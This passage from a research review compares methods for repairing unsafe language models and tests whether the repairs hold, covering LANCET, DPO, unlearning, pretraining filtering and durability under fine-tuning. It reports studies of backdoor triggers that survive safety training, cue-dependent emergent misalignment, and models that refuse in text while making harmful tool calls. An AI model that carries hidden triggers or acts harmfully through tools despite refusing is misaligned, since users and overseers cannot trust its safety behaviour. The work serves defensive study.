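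LANCET scored 0.587 on new prompts when the queries were averaged and 0.657 when examples were scored against single queries (lower is better). On the query prompts, single queries did better, with 0.581 against 0.616. Averaging seems to have made the repair broader but somewhat less precise on the known cases.

### Results on two older models

The researchers repeated the comparison on Anthropic-HH with OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. Harmfulness on new prompts was:

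| Model | OPT-2.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0.708 ± 0.051 | 0.597 ± 0.097 |
| Retrained without unsafe data | 0.472 ± 0.058 | 0.485 ± 0.087 |
| SFT on corrections | 0.566 ± 0.049 | 0.585 ± 0.039 |
| DPO on corrections | 0.521 ± 0.045 | 0.532 ± 0.088 |
| LANCET | 0.476 ± 0.032 | 0.493 ± 0.047 |

Averaged over the two models, harmfulness fell by 16.8 points out of 100 with LANCET, 12.6 with DPO and 7.7 with SFT. Helpfulness fell by 2.6 points with LANCET, 4.3 with DPO and about 6 with SFT.

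LANCET's lead over DPO is much less secure here. On Llama 2, LANCET's range (0.446 to 0.540) falls entirely within DPO's (0.444 to 0.620) and even overlaps with that of the unrepaired model. The two methods' ranges also overlap on OPT.

DPO generalised to new prompts in this experiment, which it had failed to do on Llama 3.1. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Retraining without the unsafe data lowered harmfulness by 17.4 points on average, slightly more than LANCET did, whereas on Llama 3.1 LANCET had appeared to do better than retraining.

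### Were the corrections a fair opponent?

Zhang and colleagues call SFT and DPO on corrected responses "human correction" methods, but say the corrections were based on GPT-4o. They don't explain what people contributed, so the experiment is best treated as a comparison with AI feedback. It also doesn't test RLHF.

The number of corrections, which the paper doesn't give, may matter more than who wrote them. Presumably each query prompt received one, which would mean 92 for Llama 3.1. The SFT and DPO runs used batches of 32 and otherwise the same settings as the original training, which lasted two epochs (passes through the data). If they also ran for two epochs, 92 corrections would have filled about six batches, not counting the old data mixed in. By comparison, LANCET trained for 4,000 steps.

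DPO may have done well on the query prompts but not on new ones because it was trained on good answers to a few dozen specific requests, while LANCET retrieved related examples from the whole training set. A team collecting preferences for a real repair would normally write many more prompts. A more informative test would have trained DPO on corrected responses to the same examples that LANCET retrieved, for the same number of steps.

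The researchers also may have given LANCET an advantage over some of the other methods when they chose its final checkpoint. They saved the model at different points in training and kept the version with the best helpfulness score minus harmfulness score on a validation set. They say they did the same for one unlearning method, but don't mention it for SFT or DPO. Models of the same kind graded both the validation outputs and the final results. Because the selection favours checkpoints that those models score highly, it could have raised LANCET's results even if the validation and test prompts were different.

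In an extreme case, a broken model can score well on that measure. Plain gradient ascent, one of the other methods, damaged Llama 3.1 so badly that its output was chaotic. Its harmfulness scores were 0.157 and 0.104, and both its helpfulness scores were 0.035. For every other model, the paper's overall score is the sum of the two harmfulness scores minus the sum of the two helpfulness scores, and lower is better. By that formula, the broken model scores 0.191, which is better than LANCET's 0.214. The paper lists the broken model's score as 1.691, probably by mistake, and leaves the model out of the comparison.

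The quality grades are inconclusive. LANCET led DPO by a wide margin, 5.82 to 4.64, but the paper's authors did the grading, and the paper doesn't say that they were unaware of which model wrote each response.

### How much did attribution contribute?

LANCET combines a way of choosing examples with a way of training on them, and its success could come from either. On BeaverTails, Zhang and colleagues exchanged each part for an alternative. The alternative training method was unlearning, which pushes down the harmful examples without pairing them with good ones. For Llama 2, the results were:

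| Ranking | Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Unlearning | 0.194 | 0.664 |
| EK-FAC | LANCET's loss | 0.170 | 0.688 |
| LinFAC | Unlearning | 0.184 | 0.597 |
| LinFAC | LANCET's loss | 0.165 | 0.722 |

The training method mattered more than the choice between the two rankings, especially for helpfulness. For OPT, LinFAC's ranking lowered harmfulness by about 0.03 whichever training method was used, and training with LANCET's loss again improved helpfulness.

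Both rankings use influence scores, so these results don't show whether influence scores were necessary. The unlearning experiments provide some evidence, since harmfulness on Llama 2 fell from 0.221 to 0.194 when the researchers chose the examples to unlearn by EK-FAC instead of keyword search alone. But the EK-FAC version was the only unlearning method that benefited from checkpoint selection. The researchers did not try LANCET's loss on pairs chosen by keyword search, by a safety classifier or at random. In the OLMo 2 experiments, an LLM judge was about as useful as attribution for finding harmful pairs, and it might have been here too. The study therefore can't show that LANCET beat DPO because of attribution.

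### Unlearning compared with RLHF

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), published a year before LANCET, compared RLHF with training on bad responses alone. Its method doesn't involve attribution. The harmful answers it uses can come from users' reports or from people deliberately testing the model, and needn't have been in the training data. But it raises the similar question of whether acting directly on bad examples can replace collecting judgements about good ones.

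The method minimises a combination of three losses:

−ε₁ L(harmful answers) + ε₂ L(random answers) + ε₃ KL(original model ‖ new model)

The minus sign makes the harmful answers less likely. The second term trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with unrelated text from other data, and the third keeps its responses to ordinary prompts close to the original ones. The constants ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ weight the three terms.

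Yao and colleagues ran this on OPT-1.3B with harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also ran full RLHF on the same dataset, including SFT, a reward model and PPO. On 200 harmful prompts that the unlearning had not used, the results were:

| Method | Harmful responses | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53% | 0.804 |
| SFT | 38% | 0.807 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.876 |
| Unlearning, without random answers | 3% | 0.101 |
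| Unlearning, with random answers | 7% | 0.818 |
| Unlearning, with a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.816 |

Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in a response. The version without random answers tied for the lowest rate of harmful responses, but its diversity was 0.101 because its replies were mostly blank space or nonsense, and a blank reply counts as harmless. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a developer with few resources should prioritise stopping harmful output over producing good answers. The version with random answers produced more varied output, but it was still unrelated to the question, and the rate of harmful responses was no better than RLHF's.

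The most useful version replaced the random answers with a stock refusal. It matched the lowest rate of harmful responses and gave a readable reply. However, somebody had to supply the refusal, so the improvement came from adding a judgement about what the model should do, as it did when rewriting SFT data.

Yao and colleagues report that unlearning took about 2% of RLHF's computing time, measured as running time on a single A100 graphics processor. Unlearning used 1,000 batches of two examples, while RLHF had three training stages. They left most of RLHF's settings at their defaults but chose loss weights for unlearning separately for each model. They didn't test whether a much shorter RLHF run would have done nearly as well, so the 2% compares two particular runs and doesn't show the least computing each method needs. It also excludes data collection, since both methods used an existing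 dataset.

The method did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it against LANCET. On Llama 3.1, it lowered harmfulness on the query prompts from 0.784 to 0.734 but raised it on new prompts from 0.723 to 0.783. It did better on BeaverTails, where it lowered Llama 2's harmfulness from 0.391 to 0.294, while LANCET lowered it to 0.165. It also lowered helpfulness from 0.710 to 0.593, while LANCET left helpfulness about the same.

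These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the two studies used different data and measured harm differently. Zhang and colleagues gave the method training examples retrieved by keyword search, while Yao and colleagues used a dataset of known harmful answers. Developers should still be cautious about expecting the first study's near-zero rates, particularly as unlearning can be hard to tune. In one of Yao and colleagues' early runs, the loss on harmful answers had risen above 60 after 200 batches, but the model kept producing harmful text until about the 1,000th batch.

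### Feedback during pretraining or afterwards

Both LANCET and unlearning start from a model that has already learned the fault. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether preventing the fault during pretraining is better. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic text, personal information and badly formatted Python code. Despite the title, the feedback came from automatic tools: a toxicity classifier, a personal information detector and a code style checker.

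One approach, filtering, removed the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the others to keep the amount of training the same. Another, conditional training, kept every document but put a marker before each sentence or line, labelling it good or bad. The researchers then gave the trained model the "good" marker so that it would produce good text. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

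Filtering was always the best or second-best approach at reducing unwanted text. How much it reduced the model's ability depended on how the researchers measured ability. For personal information and code, filtering moved the model's predictions further from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model, than any other approach did. But filtering out toxic text lowered the model's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, only from 72.1 to 71.0. With 100 attempts at each coding problem, the filtered model solved about as many as the ordinary one.

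Korbak and colleagues then compared models trained with feedback throughout pretraining with models that had ordinary pretraining first and feedback only for the last half or last tenth of the tokens. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. Adversarial prompts were also less effective against the models trained with feedback from the start. One of these models leaked as much personal information after ten rounds of adversarial prompting as a model with late feedback leaked after one.

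This supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that new data may not fully override old data. But the models with late feedback also received less of it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and quantity. Even the last tenth of training was a far larger share than developers usually devote to feedback.

The result is also weak evidence for filtering over RLHF, because the main comparison used conditional training, which keeps the bad data, and the later feedback was supervised training. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results. They also compared early and late feedback for the other approaches, including filtering, and found that early feedback tended to help more with approaches that worked better. None of the approaches used influence scores to decide which data were bad.

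### What each study compared

| Study | Compared | Held equal | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Further training on influence-ranked examples, against SFT and DPO on corrections based on GPT-4o | Faulty model, test prompts and grading models | Fresh human preferences, RLHF, the number of corrections, and LANCET's loss on examples chosen without influence scores |
| Yao and colleagues | Unlearning harmful answers, against SFT and full RLHF | Starting model, source dataset and test prompts | Attribution, and RLHF runs of different lengths |
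| Korbak and colleagues | Automatic feedback throughout pretraining, against the same kind of feedback later | Model size, training text and total tokens | Attribution, human labels, RLHF results and equal amounts of feedback |

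## Whether a repair holds on new prompts and after further training

A repaired model can pass its tests and still fail when people phrase requests in new ways, connect it to tools such as web search or email, or fine-tune it on their own data. Each of these changes needs a separate test.

A developer would test OLMo 2 on new wordings by keeping the harmful requests and changing the instructions around them, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. They would test it in a new setting by giving it a tool that sends messages and checking whether it uses the tool to carry out a harmful request. To see whether the repair lasts, they would fine-tune the repaired model on harmless data and repeat all the tests.

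A repair can do well on the original prompts and badly on these tests because training data rarely determine how broadly a model should apply what it learns. A model trained to refuse certain requests could learn to refuse harmful requests in general or only those that look like the training prompts, since both behaviours fit the data equally well.

Suppose one repair lowers the rate of a fault from 8% to 1% on ordinary prompts but leaves it at 8% on prompts that resemble the bad training data, while another lowers it to 2% on both. The first repair does better on a test of ordinary prompts, and its overall fault rate is also lower when fewer than a seventh of users' prompts resemble the bad data. However, it does not help the people who send those prompts.

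### Faults that return with the right cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in models with emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it using SFT, not RLHF, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. But when a system prompt asked it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, its rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher.

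That higher rate was still only 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400 (800 from each of three training runs). A version of GPT-4o without the bad training gave no such answers, and the same pattern appeared with a different set of harmless examples.

The effect was much larger when they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. With the prompt, it was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was. GPT-4.1's rates were higher, at 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared with the prompt even when 5% of the data was insecure code.

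An imperfect deletion leaves a mixture of this kind. In Rosser and Lee's finance experiment, the model showed no misalignment on the test after the LLM judge's deletions, although just under 3% of the remaining data was still bad advice. Prompts written to resemble the bad financial advice might still bring out the misalignment.

Measuring the model's activations could help detect such a hidden fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) identified a feature in GPT-4o's activations that represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad code or bad health advice, the feature became substantially more active, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers in the standard test.

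A developer who doesn't know what the bad data contained is unlikely to guess the right cue. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered the standard questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Attribution could help here even if the developer repairs the model with new preferences, because the developer can look for cues to test in the highest-ranked training examples.

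In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave maliciously when they saw a trigger, and this behaviour persisted through SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that similar triggers can arise unintentionally, and that a standard repair can leave them in place.

### From chat to tool use

A model with tools can write instructions that another program carries out, such as a command to send a message. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models with tools. All six sometimes refused a harmful request in their text while making the tool call that carried it out. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and also found that refusals in chat did not reliably predict what a model did with tools. Models went ahead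 with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

Both studies tested finished models, so they don't show how much of a particular repair carries over from chat to tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer, because it fine-tuned models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, and then tested their tool use on other kinds of harmful request. The rate at which models went ahead with harmful requests fell most for Mistral-Nemo-12B, by 61.5 percentage points, compared with 54.8 for Hermes-3 and only 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still made 95–99% of the harmless calls. Llama-3.2-3B also became safer, but its rate of harmless calls fell to 80.7%.

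Chat training can therefore improve behaviour with tools, but the size of the improvement varies widely. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between models are uncertain. The study trained models to refuse in writing and did not test RLHF on chat comparisons, whose effects might carry over to tool use better or worse.

One reason for the gap may be that a harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up after it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) suggests this for models that work with images, and also suggests that these models focus on reporting the tool results rather than on whether to answer at all. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer restored some refusals.

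This explanation is probably incomplete. *Behavior Beyond Text* examined the activations of five models and found that, in four of them, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal left most of the unsafe calls in place in four of the five models. When an unsafe call did disappear, the model had usually made no call at all instead of a safer one.

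A team collecting preferences can address this by including tool use in its prompts and comparing whole sequences of actions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains models on such comparisons, using about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. An LLM judge supplies the preferences, so this is AI feedback. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and others can be done either safely or unsafely. The model has to learn to do this last group safely rather than refuse.

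Attribution seems less suited to teaching safe tool use. A developer could build a query set from harmful tool calls, but the method may find little if the training data contain few examples of tool use. Deleting data also can't teach the model to do a risky task safely.

### How little training reverses a fault

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on correct code. After 35 updates of four examples each (140 in total), the misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment.

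At the end of this training, the model trained on correct code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from the same subject may reverse the original training more effectively, while data from another subject mainly suppresses its broader effects. On a wider range of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds remained above their original levels after 180 updates. The researchers also warn that other faults may be harder to reverse.

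If 140 good examples can undo the broad effects of 6,000 bad ones, the bad examples probably strengthened tendencies the model already had. A small repair may therefore be enough, without tracing the bad data. It also suggests that a small amount of bad data could bring the fault back.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a repair survives further training by training Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

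The experiment used only one model, so its results may not apply to others. Still, it shows how a superficial difference between good and bad examples can make a repair look stronger than it is. The same could happen with preference pairs if the preferred responses are consistently longer, and labellers often favour longer responses. A developer can guard against this by matching the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

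In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of retraining models that earlier fine-tuning had made unsafe. They found that DPO generally restored safety best, though it somewhat weakened other abilities. They also found that repeated rounds of damage and repair made further repairs harder.

A model doesn't need to see bad data for a repair to weaken. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning data can also reduce safety. It describes a theory in which a model resists changes to its behaviour much as a spring resists stretching. The force towards what the model learned from a dataset D is

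F ∝ |D| · ΔKL(p_θ ‖ p_D)

Here |D| is the size of the dataset, and the other term measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from what it learned from that dataset. Pretraining uses far more data than any later stage, so the theory predicts that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretrained behaviour.

If the theory is right, a repair made by preference training may not hold whenever the pretrained model already had the fault. The same is true of a repair that deletes SFT or preference data, because it leaves the pretrained model unchanged. OLMo 2 refused harmful requests after SFT, but that doesn't show it would have refused them after pretraining alone.

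### Removing data before pretraining

Removing the relevant data before pretraining might avoid this problem, because the model would have no earlier behaviour to return to. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge about biological threats. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the subject.

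To find those documents, they first listed terms common in specialist papers. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version also sent flagged documents from the last part of training to a classifier, which restored the ones it classified as acceptable. Both versions greatly lowered the models' scores on questions about the subject, with little effect on other knowledge.

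The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. All the models learned from it, but the filtered ones still performed worse on the subject than the unfiltered model had before this fine-tuning. EleutherAI, one of the organisations involved, calls this tamper-resistance in its article *Deep Ignorance*, but doesn't claim that filtering would withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

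O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking on the unfiltered model. This method disrupts a finished model's activations when the model processes harmful material. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but its effect disappeared after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia test is closer to what most customers do, since they aren't trying to remove a safeguard.

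In a test where the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so filtering gave little protection. Circuit breaking worked better in this test, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But none of the defences held when the model was fine-tuned and also given the missing information in the prompt.

This study supports attribution-based repair only indirectly. The researchers chose documents by their content, without calculating influence scores. They also removed knowledge, whereas most of the faults discussed so far are tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests or flattering the user. Their models had no instruction training and were tested with multiple-choice questions.

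How well data filtering holds up under fine-tuning may depend heavily on whether it targets knowledge or tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suggests that precise facts come from a few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from many kinds of text. Tice and colleagues' results are more encouraging for tendencies, but the lasting benefit came largely from adding documents about well-behaved AI.

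Tracing a tendency back to pretraining is also difficult. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features behind emergent misalignment. Many were stories about villains and domination, which seem like plausible sources, but fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The experiment added documents instead of removing them, and the search used a substitute for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that deleting the most closely matching documents would remove the tendency.

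### Tests of attribution-based repairs

Attribution-based repairs passed some tests on new prompts in both the OLMo 2 and LANCET studies. We know of no tests of whether these repairs survive further fine-tuning or hold in multi-step tasks with tools, though such tests may exist.

A repair made by retraining without the bad examples could last longer than one made by training on new preferences, because the retrained model never learns the fault from those examples and so can't revert to behaviour learned from them. The results on emergent misalignment weaken this argument, since a model may already have the tendency before the bad data strengthen it. LANCET wouldn't have this advantage in any case, because it trains the faulty model further, as a preference repair does.

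To compare how well the repairs last, researchers could give the unrepaired model and each repaired one the same further fine-tuning. If U is the fault rate of the unrepaired model and R that of a repaired one, the share of the repair that remains is

(U after − R after) / (U before − R before)

Suppose further fine-tuning raises the unrepaired model's fault rate from 8% to 10% and the repaired model's from 2% to 7%. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 3, so half of the repair remains. Looking only at the repaired model would exaggerate the loss, because the fine-tuning also made the unrepaired model worse.

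Researchers should train the repaired models further on harmless data as well as on a small amount of bad data, then measure the fault both with and without cues from the original bad examples. This would take little compute compared with the rest of the experiment. Xiao and Aranguri had to repeat DPO in full to check each change to the data, but a durability test could start from the models they had already retrained.
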